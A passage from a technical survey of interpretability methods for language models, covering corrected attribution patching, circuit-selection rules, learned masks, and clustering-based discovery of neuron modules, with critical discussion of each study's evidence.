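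More accurate scores barely changed the overall ranking. Zhang and Wang measured agreement with the exact ranking by Kendall's $\tau$. For the plain estimate, $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on indirect object identification (about 68% of pairs of heads in the right order) to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall (about 86%). The correction raised $\tau$ by at most about 0.015.

The correction mattered more for individual heads near the cut. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which helps to mark repeated names, ranks 7th of 144 by its true effect of 0.765. The plain estimate is 0.174, which puts the head 27th, just outside a circuit of 26 heads. The corrected estimate is 0.404, about half the true effect, but enough to put the head 12th.

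Unlike plain attribution patching, the correction needs a separate calculation for each head, because a joint calculation would mix in interactions between heads. To reduce computation, Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only heads with a high reliability score, which is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the plain estimate. On GPT-2 Small, they report 97% of the benefit for 28% of the computation. But calculating a head's score already requires its curvature term, which is the single-step correction. The score can therefore save computation only when it is used to select heads for a more computationally intensive method, such as multi-step correction or exact patching.

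*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few components exactly, then uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the others. It counts the exact measurements toward the method's compute. It also warns that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, since testing a circuit changes many components together.

### Ranking without contrast prompts

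The gradient methods above usually depend on contrast prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use paraphrases instead. They assume that what stays the same in the gradients when a prompt is reworded reflects the task, while the rest reflects the wording. Their gradients are also taken with respect to the model's weights, not its activations. The method, spectral circuit analysis, works as follows:

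1. Collect 100 examples of a task, write five paraphrases of each, and average the gradients over each example's paraphrases.
2. For each layer, stack the 100 averaged gradients into one matrix for the attention heads and another for the MLP block.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to each matrix, which finds the main directions in which the gradients lie, and keep enough directions to account for 95% of their total squared size.
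4. Score each unit by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how closely the gradients in its group point the same way across examples.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the rankings of attention heads were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better among the top ten heads. On indirect object identification, all of the top ten heads belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, so the decomposition seems to help.

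The method still uses some contrasts. Its metric compares a right answer with a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues needed contrast prompts to test the finished rankings. The researcher also has to write paraphrases that preserve the task. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the method with relevance patching or try it on a model with more than about 160 million weights. Storing a gradient for every weight and example would take much more memory in a larger model.

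### Neurons and learned features

A gradient estimate should be more accurate for a small component than for a large one, because halving the change in activation halves the effect but divides the leading error by four. Zhang and Wang's measurements on Pythia-410M mostly fit this. The median error was 45% for the whole residual stream and about 4% for single attention heads. For neurons, it was 35% when they patched the input to the activation function and 4% when they patched the output. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates for learned features had a correlation above 0.999 with exact patching.

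Arora and colleagues show that what counts as a neuron also affects the size of the circuit. Earlier comparisons often treated the entries of an MLP block's output vector as neurons, but each entry mixes contributions from all the neurons in the block. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. The researchers scored neurons on 300 prompt pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others. With integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. Relevance patching took one pass and made the two about the same size, at about 200 neurons.

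They also scored neurons without contrast prompts by using zero as the comparison value, so the score is the activation times the relevance-patching gradient. The neuron circuits remained compact. This version also counts signals that a matched contrast would cancel out.

There are too many pairs of neurons to score every edge between them, so Arora and colleagues first kept only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which left up to 500,000 possible edges. They then stopped gradients from passing through other MLP blocks, so that each edge score measured only the direct influence of one neuron on another. Circuits with about 100,000 of these edges were over 80% faithful. So although a set of 200 neurons makes a short list, the connections between neurons are still too complicated for a person to read.

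Samuel Marks and colleagues had earlier scored learned features in the same way, in their work on sparse feature circuits. They score each feature with integrated gradients, keep those above a threshold, and score the edges between them. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, Jafari and colleagues confirmed that about 100 features account for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons account for only half. This conflicts with Arora and colleagues' result on Llama-3.1-8B, but the models differ greatly in size, and how the studies defined a neuron may also have contributed.

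Feature circuits, unlike neuron circuits, rely on a sparse autoencoder that reproduces the model's vectors imperfectly. Researchers put whatever it misses into an error node, which they treat as another component. When Jafari and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance collapsed, so part of the computation was in those nodes, which have no interpretation.

Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace features on a single prompt. The graphs use cross-layer transcoders, which are learned dictionaries that approximate the computation of the MLP blocks instead of only rewriting their vectors. When attention weights and normalisation are held constant for that prompt, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. These contributions are the graph's edges.

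Arora and colleagues repeated one of the Anthropic examples with neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and used relevance patching to select 257 neurons. From these they chose 23 by hand, using automatically written descriptions, and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer in the expected way, but because the selection relied on human judgement, the resulting diagram doesn't show how complete the explanation is. They also point out that the Anthropic work compared its features only with neurons selected by activation, not by gradient, which is a weak neuron baseline.

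### High scores that do not add up to a circuit

Direct logit attribution normally measures how much each component's own contribution to the final residual stream raises the right answer's logit. It needs no gradients because the final stream is the sum of these contributions. But it ignores effects through later components, so a head that marks a repeated name for other heads to use can score close to zero.

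van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, use the term differently, for patching components one at a time and recording the change in the answer's logit. They studied a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a set of numbers. To build a circuit for producing the sine function, they patched every component and then restored them one by one, starting with the highest score. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the circuit needed almost all components to become faithful. A search over whole sets found a faithful circuit of 57 components.

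Like jointly required heads, these components may have no effect until enough of them are restored. Gradient estimates of individual effects would have the same problem. But this model is unusual because its vocabulary has only about 20 tokens and even the good circuits contained 40% to 78% of its components, so single-component rankings may work better on language models.

### Top-K and thresholds

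Keeping the top $K$ components gives the set with the highest total score for its size. It would also be the best-performing set of that size if the components' effects were additive. But the choice of $K$ is arbitrary. Keeping the top 10% of the heads and blocks in Gemma-2-2B gives 23 components, whether the task depends on three components or a hundred. Many researchers, including Syed and colleagues, avoid picking one value by testing circuits of many sizes, but anyone who wants to edit or describe the circuit still has to choose a size.

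As with exact patching, the set also depends on whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores. Absolute scores are suited to reproducing the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, while a circuit chosen by signed scores can perform better than the full model.

Li and Subramani take the top $K$% of components on each prompt, then keep those that appear in at least a share $P$ of the prompts' sets. This prevents a few prompts with extreme scores from determining the result, but it adds a second arbitrary threshold. With $K$ at 10%, raising $P$ from 50% to 85% reduced the necessity of the selected neurons from about 51 percentage points to between 5 and 19. A reader who saw only the results at 85% would think the selected neurons mattered much less.

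A threshold keeps every component whose score exceeds a fixed value, so the size of the set can vary with the task. In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. This rule favours components with large individual effects. If 1,000 neurons each contributed 0.1%, they would account for the entire score, but the threshold would exclude them all.

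### Building connected paths

If we rank edges, the top $K$ may not form a working circuit. Suppose the edge from head C to head B scores 0.9, the edge from A to the output 0.5, the edge from D to the output 0.3, and the edge from B to A 0.1. B affects the output through many weak edges like this last one. The top three edges include C to B but no edge out of B, so C's signal cannot reach the output through B. Pruning the edge from C to B then leaves a circuit of two edges.

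Hanna and colleagues instead build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into something already in the circuit. In the example, they add the edges from A to the output, from D to the output, and from B to A, in that order. All three edges are connected, so none of the budget is wasted.

This greedy rule adds the best available edge at each step without looking ahead, so it may not find the best circuit of a given size. It can't add the strong edge from C until it has added the weaker edge from B to A. With a budget of three edges, the circuit would include B but leave out its most important input. The researcher still has to choose the number of edges.

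### Learned masks

A learned mask, like the adjustable edge strengths that Li and Janson trained, combines scoring and selection. Each edge $e$ gets a strength $z_e$ between 0 and 1. At 1 it passes along its activation from the target prompt, at 0 its activation from the contrast prompt, and in between a mixture of the two. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the strengths, roughly to minimise

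$$D(M, M_z) + \lambda \sum_e z_e,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the predictions of the full model $M$ and the masked model $M_z$, and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping an edge. Edge Pruning, which Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known method of this kind. Barez and colleagues report that learned masks usually find smaller circuits than patching or gradient scores do. They also describe a newer version that learns masks for whole blocks and single neurons together, so the researcher doesn't have to settle on one unit in advance.

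Training the strengths together accounts for combinations of components. If a task needs both of two heads, removing either raises $D$, so the mask keeps both as long as that increase exceeds the penalty for keeping them. If either head is enough, keeping both adds a penalty of $2\lambda$, while keeping one adds only $\lambda$ and gives the same predictions. The mask then drops one, so, like ACDC, it can return a faithful circuit that leaves out a working backup.

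The choice of $\lambda$, or of a target size in methods that set one, is arbitrary. A strength such as 0.6 must also be rounded to 0 or 1 after training, and the rounded circuit may perform differently from the trained one, so it needs a fresh test. Training takes many more passes than a gradient ranking. Seth and colleagues' toolkit, *CircuitKIT* (2026), includes both kinds of method so that users can compare their circuits on the same task. One of its mask methods, IBCircuit, doesn't need contrast prompts.

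Van Breda and Acar searched for masks without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that samples many sets of components and moves towards the better ones. It minimises

$$F(C) = |C| + 100\sum_i \max\big(0,\, T_i - S_i(C)\big),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of components in the circuit, $S_i$ is a performance score and $T_i$ is its required level. Falling short of a requirement by 0.1 costs as much as keeping ten extra components. The search mostly found smaller circuits than removing components one at a time, where an early removal can prevent a better combination later. It doesn't require a fixed circuit size, but the researcher has to decide how much performance the circuit may lose. Van Breda and Acar allowed a drop of ten percentage points, a limit they chose by trial, and a stricter limit could have required larger circuits.

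## Grouping components first and asking afterwards what they do

Before researchers can rank components by gradient or learn a mask, they must choose a capability and collect inputs for it. A clustering-first method instead needs a measure of how similar two components are and an algorithm that groups similar ones.

The similarity between components can be measured from their weights, activations or gradients. Researchers developed most of these measures between 2020 and 2023 on small networks, many of them image classifiers, so the early findings are now mainly of historical interest. But the early work had better controls than some later work on language models.

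### Splitting a network by its weights

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* treated a trained network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and two neurons in adjacent layers have an edge as strong as the absolute value of the weight between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, replaced that paper with a fuller study of more and larger networks. Both judge a division into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by its normalised cut,

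$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$ and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all its neurons' edges. Each term is the share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it, so a lower n-cut means more separate clusters.

There are too many possible divisions to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one approximately:

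1. Build a matrix $A$ of edge strengths and a diagonal matrix $D$ with each neuron's total edge strength.
2. Compute the $k$ eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D - A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Strongly connected neurons tend to have similar values in these eigenvectors.
3. Use each neuron's $k$ values as its coordinates, and group nearby neurons with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ movable centres.

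Any network with a few strong weights and many weak ones will have some clusters by chance. The 2020 paper therefore compared each network with 320 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and 90% of their weights had been pruned. All ten networks trained on small pictures of clothing were more clusterable (had a lower n-cut) than all their shuffled copies. The same was true of seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits, but of only one trained on photographs of objects and animals. Five of the networks trained on photographs were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies.

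The differences were small even where they were consistent. With four clusters, the clothing networks had an average n-cut of 1.880, compared with 1.992 for their shuffled versions. Dividing these figures by four gives the share of a typical cluster's connection strength that led outside it, which was 47% for the trained networks and 50% for the shuffled ones. Training with dropout lowered the 47% to 43%. The paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic".

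Clusters also formed in networks whose task had no meaningful parts. Networks that memorised random labels for random images became about as clusterable as the clothing networks. Those that failed to memorise the labels mostly stayed close in clusterability to their shuffled versions. Clusters therefore seem to come with learning, but a cluster in the weights need not perform a task that a person would recognise.

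Filan and colleagues found some evidence that the structure of a task affects how clusterable a network becomes. They trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version both images belonged to the same class, and in the other the network had to add the two class numbers, which rewards processing each half separately. Networks trained on the addition version were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions. Large classifiers trained by other researchers were also more clusterable than nearly all their shuffled versions, but mid-sized ones trained without pruning generally were not.

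The method needs no data, so it can't depend on a biased choice of prompts. Without data, though, it can't show what a cluster does. Using absolute values also hides whether a connection excites or suppresses a neuron. The method is harder to apply to transformers because the residual stream lets each component influence every later one, which makes the graph much denser than one with edges only between adjacent layers.

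### Removing clusters and random sets of the same size

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) added a causal test in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They clustered the neurons of image classifiers, either by weights or by how strongly their activations correlated, and split any cluster that spanned several layers into one part per layer. They then removed each part and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing each of 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

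They summarised the comparison in two ways. If $p_i$ is a cluster's position among its random sets, with low values for the most damaging clusters, the Fisher statistic is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i.$$

One measure would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random sets, and it rises when unusually many clusters rank near the top. The other measure is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the damage from removing a cluster and $\mu$ is the average damage from removing its random sets. It equals 1 when $x$ and $\mu$ are equal for every cluster.

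The two measures can disagree. In a mid-sized classifier clustered by weights, the Fisher statistic was 1.50, so more clusters than expected were very important. But the average effect was 0.68, so the typical cluster mattered less than neurons picked at random. For a single cluster, 0.68 would mean about half the damage of a random set. Perhaps the algorithm also puts barely used neurons into clusters of their own, since Filan and colleagues had found small groups that were almost disconnected from the rest of the network.

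Removing a cluster rarely hurt performance on some image classes much more than on others. For most clusterings, the harm was less concentrated in particular classes than the harm from removing random sets of neurons. Clusters based on weights did about as well as clusters based on activations, which surprised Hod and colleagues because the weights contain no direct information about how neurons respond to data. They recommend using clustering to screen for groups worth studying, since their tests don't identify what a group does.

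### Neurons with similar inputs or similar effects

Two neurons can respond to the same inputs and still affect the output differently. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) clustered neurons by upstream similarity and by downstream similarity in 249 small networks that classify handwritten digits, then compared the results. They measured upstream similarity by whether two neurons' activations vary together or respond to the same changes in the image, and downstream similarity by whether changing the neurons has related effects on the output or the loss.

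Their algorithm chooses the number of clusters by maximising a modularity score,

$$Q = \sum_k \left(w_k - s_k^2\right),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of all pairwise similarity that lies inside cluster $k$, and $s_k$ is that share plus half of the similarity between the cluster's neurons and all others. The squared term is the amount expected inside the cluster by chance. Suppose two clusters each contain 40% of the similarity and the other 20% lies between them. Then each $s_k$ is 0.5, and $Q$ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Putting all the neurons in one cluster gives 1 − 1 = 0.

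Clusterings based on different upstream measures usually agreed with each other, as did those based on different downstream measures, but upstream and downstream clusterings of the same layer agreed little. If this holds in language models, neurons that fire together on code may not do the same job when the model writes code. The disagreement fits Shilov and colleagues' finding that their communities passed far fewer causal tests when the grouping ignored each neuron's influence on the prediction.

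Dropout raised the modularity score $Q$ more than the other training methods Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters barely changed. They concluded that dropout makes neurons within a cluster behave almost identically, and suggested that this may explain why Filan and colleagues' networks were more clusterable with dropout. A high modularity score can therefore reflect redundant neurons rather than clusters with different functions.

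### Dividing an MLP block into experts

A mixture of experts is a model that divides its MLP blocks into groups of neurons, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each input. Engineers normally build this in before training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, converted ordinary language models afterwards, mainly to make them faster. They used four of Google's T5 models, with between 60 million and three billion weights, in which most inputs activate fewer than 10% of the neurons. The conversion works as follows:

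1. Take each neuron's input weights, the vector that determines which inputs activate it.
2. Group similar vectors with balanced k-means, which makes every cluster the same size, here 32 neurons.
3. Train a small network, the router, to predict which experts will be most active on a given input, and run only those.

They also tried grouping neurons directly by how often they fire together. The strength of the link between neurons $n$ and $m$ is the sum of the product of their activations, $h_n h_m$, over all inputs on which both activations are positive. A standard algorithm then divides the resulting graph into groups of equal size with strong internal links.

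Converted models kept over 95% of their performance while using 10% to 30% of their MLP weights. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers contain functional partitions, but their comparison with random groups weakens that evidence. The table gives T5-Large's accuracy, with 20% of its neurons running, at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at answering questions about a passage. "Actual activity" means choosing the experts that were most active, without having to predict them.

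| Grouping | Sentence pairs, router | Sentence pairs, actual activity | Passages, router | Passages, actual activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 87.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Input weights | 87.5 | 88.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Firing together | 87.5 | 89.1 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| Full model | 89.5 | 89.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 |

When the most active experts ran, even random groups came within about two points of the full model. So most of the retained performance comes from running whichever neurons are active, which any grouping allows to some extent. Clustering mainly made the right experts easier to predict. The experiment doesn't test whether any particular expert has its own function. Some experts in T5-Small ran on more than 80% of film reviews and others on fewer than 10%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rarely used experts may specialise in particular domains or tasks.

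Many recent language models have gated MLP blocks, in which a second set of input weights controls how much of each neuron's signal gets through. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) adapts the algorithm to these blocks by clustering the gate weights. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) uses the original approach to split each MLP block of Mistral into 128 clusters, with randomly initialised networks for comparison. This setup can be used to test whether such clusters match neurons selected for a capability.

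### Grouping inputs by their gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, clustered inputs instead of components. They suspected that a model's abilities consist of many separate skills, and wanted to list those skills without naming them first. If the model predicts two tokens using the same internal mechanism, then changing the weights in that mechanism should affect both predictions in similar ways. The method uses this idea in four steps:

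1. Collect tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently.
2. For each token, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and scale it to length one.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients, and give pairs with smaller angles a higher similarity.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the similarities, then read the examples in each cluster to see what they have in common.

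Michaud and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 tokens in the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights outside its token vectors. Even at this size, the gradients for those weights contain 190 billion numbers. Most clusters grouped examples where the model had to predict the same token, usually for a consistent reason. One more abstract cluster contained number sequences that the model had to continue, each with a different correct token.

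The method assumes that each token belongs to one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". They found that predictions of most tokens improve at several different model sizes, which they interpret as a sign that those predictions draw on several skills. The method also selects only confident predictions, which excludes skills that the model has partly learned.

After clustering inputs, finding the components would still take another step, such as running attribution patching on the inputs in a cluster. Clustering would then replace only the choice of prompts in a capability-first method.

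### Module communities

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped much larger units. Their modules are the weight matrices of Llama 2 models with about seven billion weights, seven matrices in each layer. They linked the matrices in several steps:

1. GPT-3.5 labelled questions from 174 datasets with the skills each one needs, from a list of 53 skills taken from cognitive science.
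2. For each dataset, a pruning method estimated how important each weight was and removed the least important ones. A matrix was important for the dataset if it kept a large share of its weights and the pruned model's accuracy changed little.
3. Combining the two sets of scores gave each matrix a profile of skills, and matrices with overlapping profiles received stronger links.
4. The Louvain algorithm, a standard way of finding tightly linked groups, divided the matrices into communities. Its results vary from run to run, so Bhandari and colleagues combined 100 runs.

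This method is only partly clustering-first, since it introduces the skills before clustering. The list of skills includes planning and reasoning, but also echoic memory (a person's brief memory for sounds), which is hard to apply to a model that only reads text.

The communities had significantly different mixes of skills, but the links between matrices were derived from those same skills, so some difference was likely whatever the model's structure. Bhandari and colleagues also clustered the skills by the matrices they shared and compared the clusters with four categories from cognitive science, such as language and social cognition. The scores ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

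They then trained only the matrices in one community on datasets that matched its skills. This changed the weights more than training a random selection of matrices did, but accuracy was no better. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. They conclude that skills are distributed across the model. However, the random selections replaced each matrix with one of the same type a layer or two away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, the two conditions would give similar results even if the skills were localised to a region of the model.

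### Clustering neurons and prompts together

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ULCMOD (Unsupervised LLM Cross-layer Module Discovery), which clusters neurons and prompts at the same time, so that each group of neurons comes with the prompts on which it is most active. ULCMOD produced the "Algorithmic Programming" module in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

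The method starts from a matrix with one row per MLP neuron, from every layer, and one column per prompt. If $a_{ijt}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on token $t$ of prompt $j$, which has $T_j$ tokens, the entry is the average size of the activation,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j} |a_{ijt}|,$$

rescaled so that each neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. Rescaling prevents a few very active neurons from dominating the result. It also gives a neuron whose average activity varies only between 2.0 and 2.1 as much weight as one that varies between 0 and 5.

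The researcher chooses the number of modules, $K$. Module $k$ consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of prompts $S_k$, and every neuron and every prompt must belong to exactly one module. Yu and colleagues score a division $F$ by multiplying two quantities, $\mathcal{L}(F) = \xi(F)\,B(F)$, where

$$\xi(F) = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B(F) = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

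The first is the average rescaled activation of neurons on prompts in their own module. The second is a balance score, the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts. The harmonic mean falls sharply if even one module is very small. Without the balance score, the highest activation could come from one huge module and many tiny ones.

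Suppose there are four neurons and four prompts, two sums and two translations. Neurons A and B score 1 on the sums and −1 on the translations, and neurons C and D do the reverse. Grouping A and B with the sums, and C and D with the translations, gives an average activation of 1 and a balance score of 4, so the objective is 4. Moving B to the translation module lowers the average to 0.5 and the balance score to 3. The objective falls to 1.5, so B should stay with the sums.

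An algorithm called IterD searches for a good division:

1. Start from a rough division, for example one made by k-means.
2. Keep the prompts where they are. Take each neuron in turn and move it to the module that gives the highest objective, before considering the next neuron.
3. Keep the neurons where they are, and do the same for each prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

Each move is the best one available at the time, so the final division can depend on the starting point and the order of the neurons. A neuron that is no more associated with one group of prompts than another must still be assigned to a module. Other things being equal, the balance score will place it in the smaller one, whatever its function.

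Yu and colleagues took 1,200 prompts from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They used 7,000 of the 8,400 prompts to find the modules and kept the other 1,400 for testing. To check whether the modules were informative, they averaged the activation within each module and trained a simple classifier to predict a prompt's category from those averages. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten modules. Spectral co-clustering is an older method that also groups rows and columns at the same time.

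| Method | Average activation | Balance score (millions) | Objective (millions) | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.384 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
| IterD | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |

IterD scored almost twice as high as k-means on the objective, but this is weak evidence that its modules are better. K-means doesn't try to maximise this objective, while IterD can start from a k-means division and improve it. IterD led by 4.7 percentage points on category accuracy, which is a fairer comparison. With twenty modules, it led by 2.5 points, or 35 of the 1,400 test prompts. The classifier shows only that module activity contains information about the category, which could come from vocabulary or layout.

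IterD's balance score of 35.9 million is close to the maximum. Qwen2.5-7B has 530,432 MLP neurons, so ten equal modules would each have about 53,000 neurons and 700 prompts, for a score of 37.1 million. IterD's modules must therefore have been nearly equal in size. Nothing suggests that a model uses as many neurons for translation as for programming. Modules this large also can't isolate a group as small as the eight-neuron addition community that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B.

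Yu and colleagues had a language model label five modules based on the prompts that activated each one most. The labels were instructions to adopt a role or perform a specified task, short direct queries, non-English text, creative writing, and competitive programming problems. Some of these describe the form of a prompt more than an ability. The neurons most active on short queries were concentrated in the first layers. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that information retrieval needs only early processing, but those neurons may just respond to short prompts.

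Yu and colleagues did not ablate any modules or compare them with modules from an untrained model or a shuffled activation matrix. They found that the writing module at $K = 10$ was replaced by creative, formal and professional writing modules at $K = 20$, and interpret this as a hierarchy of functions in the model. But a clustering algorithm would probably divide varied writing prompts more finely anyway when given more clusters.

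### The number of clusters and neurons with several uses

The methods differ in how much the researcher decides in advance and in whether anyone intervened on the resulting groups.

| Work | What it groups | Number of groups | Source of names | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues | Neurons, by weights | 12 | None | None |
| Hod and colleagues | Neurons, by weights or activations | 16 or 32 | None | Removal, compared with random sets |
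| Lange and colleagues | Neurons, by inputs or effects | Chosen by the algorithm | None | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Neurons in one MLP block | 64 to 512 per block | None | Running only some groups |
| Michaud and colleagues | Predicted tokens, by gradients | 400 | People reading examples | None |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices, by skills | Chosen by the algorithm | Skills listed beforehand | Training, compared with random selections |
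| Yu and colleagues | Neurons and prompts, by activity | 5 to 20 | A language model's summaries | None |

None of the methods that name their groups also ablated them. The names therefore don't show that the abilities depend on the groups.

Even when an algorithm chooses the number of groups, the choice depends on how much similarity the modularity score assumes would occur by chance. Running a method with several values of $K$ and keeping only the groups that recur would partly protect against an arbitrary choice. Yu and colleagues report that programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every level of detail they examined, but they judged this from the modules' names rather than from how many neurons the modules shared.

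Most of these methods put each neuron in exactly one cluster, so they cannot represent neurons that serve several capabilities. Such neurons are common. Many that matter for one arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B also matter for others, but each would have to go in a single operation's cluster. Yin and colleagues also found neurons that are active in all five programming languages, and a method that divided neurons by language would have to assign each of these to only one. Ablating that language's cluster would then harm performance in the other languages too, even if every other neuron in the cluster were specific to that language.

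Yu and colleagues intend each neuron's assignment to a single module to represent its primary function, and suggest examining its activations afterwards to find other functions. This would let modules overlap, but only after they had been formed without overlap. Clustering learned features might also help, since a polysemantic neuron can contribute to several features, each of which could join a different cluster. But a single feature can still serve several capabilities.

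### Abilities nobody thought to test

The best argument for clustering first is that it can reveal abilities nobody thought to look for. A researcher who ranks components for addition, translation and coding will learn nothing about an ability that isn't on the list. Michaud and colleagues found a group for number sequences without asking for one, and Yu and colleagues found one for role-playing, which wasn't among their seven categories. Shilov and colleagues also found their addition neurons in a search that didn't target addition.

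The choice of text still limits what a search can find. Yu and colleagues kept only prompts that fitted exactly one of their categories, which excluded requests that combine abilities, such as writing a program to solve a mathematical problem. An ability that a model uses once in 100,000 tokens will probably not appear in a sample of 10,000, and certainly not often enough to form a cluster. This limitation is serious because rare abilities may be the ones a researcher is least likely to think of.

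A cluster can still be the starting point for a capability-first search. Someone who found the number-sequence cluster could write target prompts such as "11, 12, 13," and contrast prompts such as "11, 42, 13," where the pattern no longer determines the next number. Patching between them would test which components the model uses to continue the sequence.

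## Comparing selected components with clusters in the same model

If part of a model handles code, ranking neurons by their importance for code should pick out many of the same neurons as clustering them without reference to code. Very few researchers have tried both methods on the same model. The most direct attempt is *Modularity in Transformers*, in which Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman compared the two methods in Mistral 7B and ViT-Base, an image-classification transformer.

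### Activation ratios and weight clusters

They selected neurons by activation ratio for each of 20 image categories, such as fish or insects, and each of 19 text collections, such as code or medical abstracts. In Mistral, they removed the highest-scoring MLP neurons until accuracy on the target text fell by 20%, which took 3.4% of the neurons on average. In ViT-Base, where they aimed for larger drops, it took 12.5%. Separately, they used the MoEfication algorithm to divide each MLP block into clusters of neurons with similar input weights, with 128 clusters per block in Mistral and 96 in ViT-Base.

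To measure how far the selected neurons gathered in a few clusters, they counted the selected neurons in each cluster and sorted the clusters from the highest count to the lowest. If $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the sorted counts, the first $j$ clusters contain a share $c_j$ of the selected neurons. Plotting these shares gives a curve, and the area under it measures concentration:

$$c_j = \frac{b_1 + \dots + b_j}{b_1 + \dots + b_k}, \qquad \text{area} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{c_{j-1} + c_j}{2}, \qquad c_0 = 0.$$

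The area is 0.5 if the selected neurons spread evenly over the clusters and close to 1.0 if they all fall in one. Suppose four clusters contain 5, 2, 1 and 0 of eight selected neurons. The cumulative shares are 0.625, 0.875, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.75.

Neurons scattered at random would give an area above 0.5, because some clusters get more of them by luck and the sorting puts those clusters first. For a block of Mistral, with about 490 selected neurons and 128 clusters, the area would be about 0.64. The highest possible area can also be below 1. In ViT-Base, the selected neurons would fill 12 of the 96 clusters even if they were packed into as few as possible, which limits the area to about 0.94.

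An untrained network is therefore a better baseline than 0.5, and Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman repeated the analysis on a randomly initialised version of each model. The selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained versions. The match with the clusters was strongest in the early layers of ViT-Base, while in Mistral it was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle. Perhaps neurons near the input or output text respond mainly to vocabulary and layout, which differ between collections and which input weights can detect directly.

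Both methods measure what activates a neuron, because the ratio compares activity and the clusters use the weights that determine activity. Lange and colleagues found that such measures agree little with measures of a neuron's effect on the output, so the match is weak evidence that either method finds the neurons the model relies on. The neurons in this comparison also differed slightly from those removed earlier, because the researchers selected the same share in every layer for this test. Selecting nearly all of a layer's neurons would have filled its clusters evenly whatever their function.

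### Shared neurons before training and damage after pruning

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman also counted how many neurons each pair of categories shared. Related categories often shared more, but the untrained models had a similar pattern of high and low overlaps. Training increased the overlap between some related categories, such as two groups of vehicles, and reduced many of the extreme overlaps. The researchers take this as evidence that a random network already contains some useful structure, which training refines.

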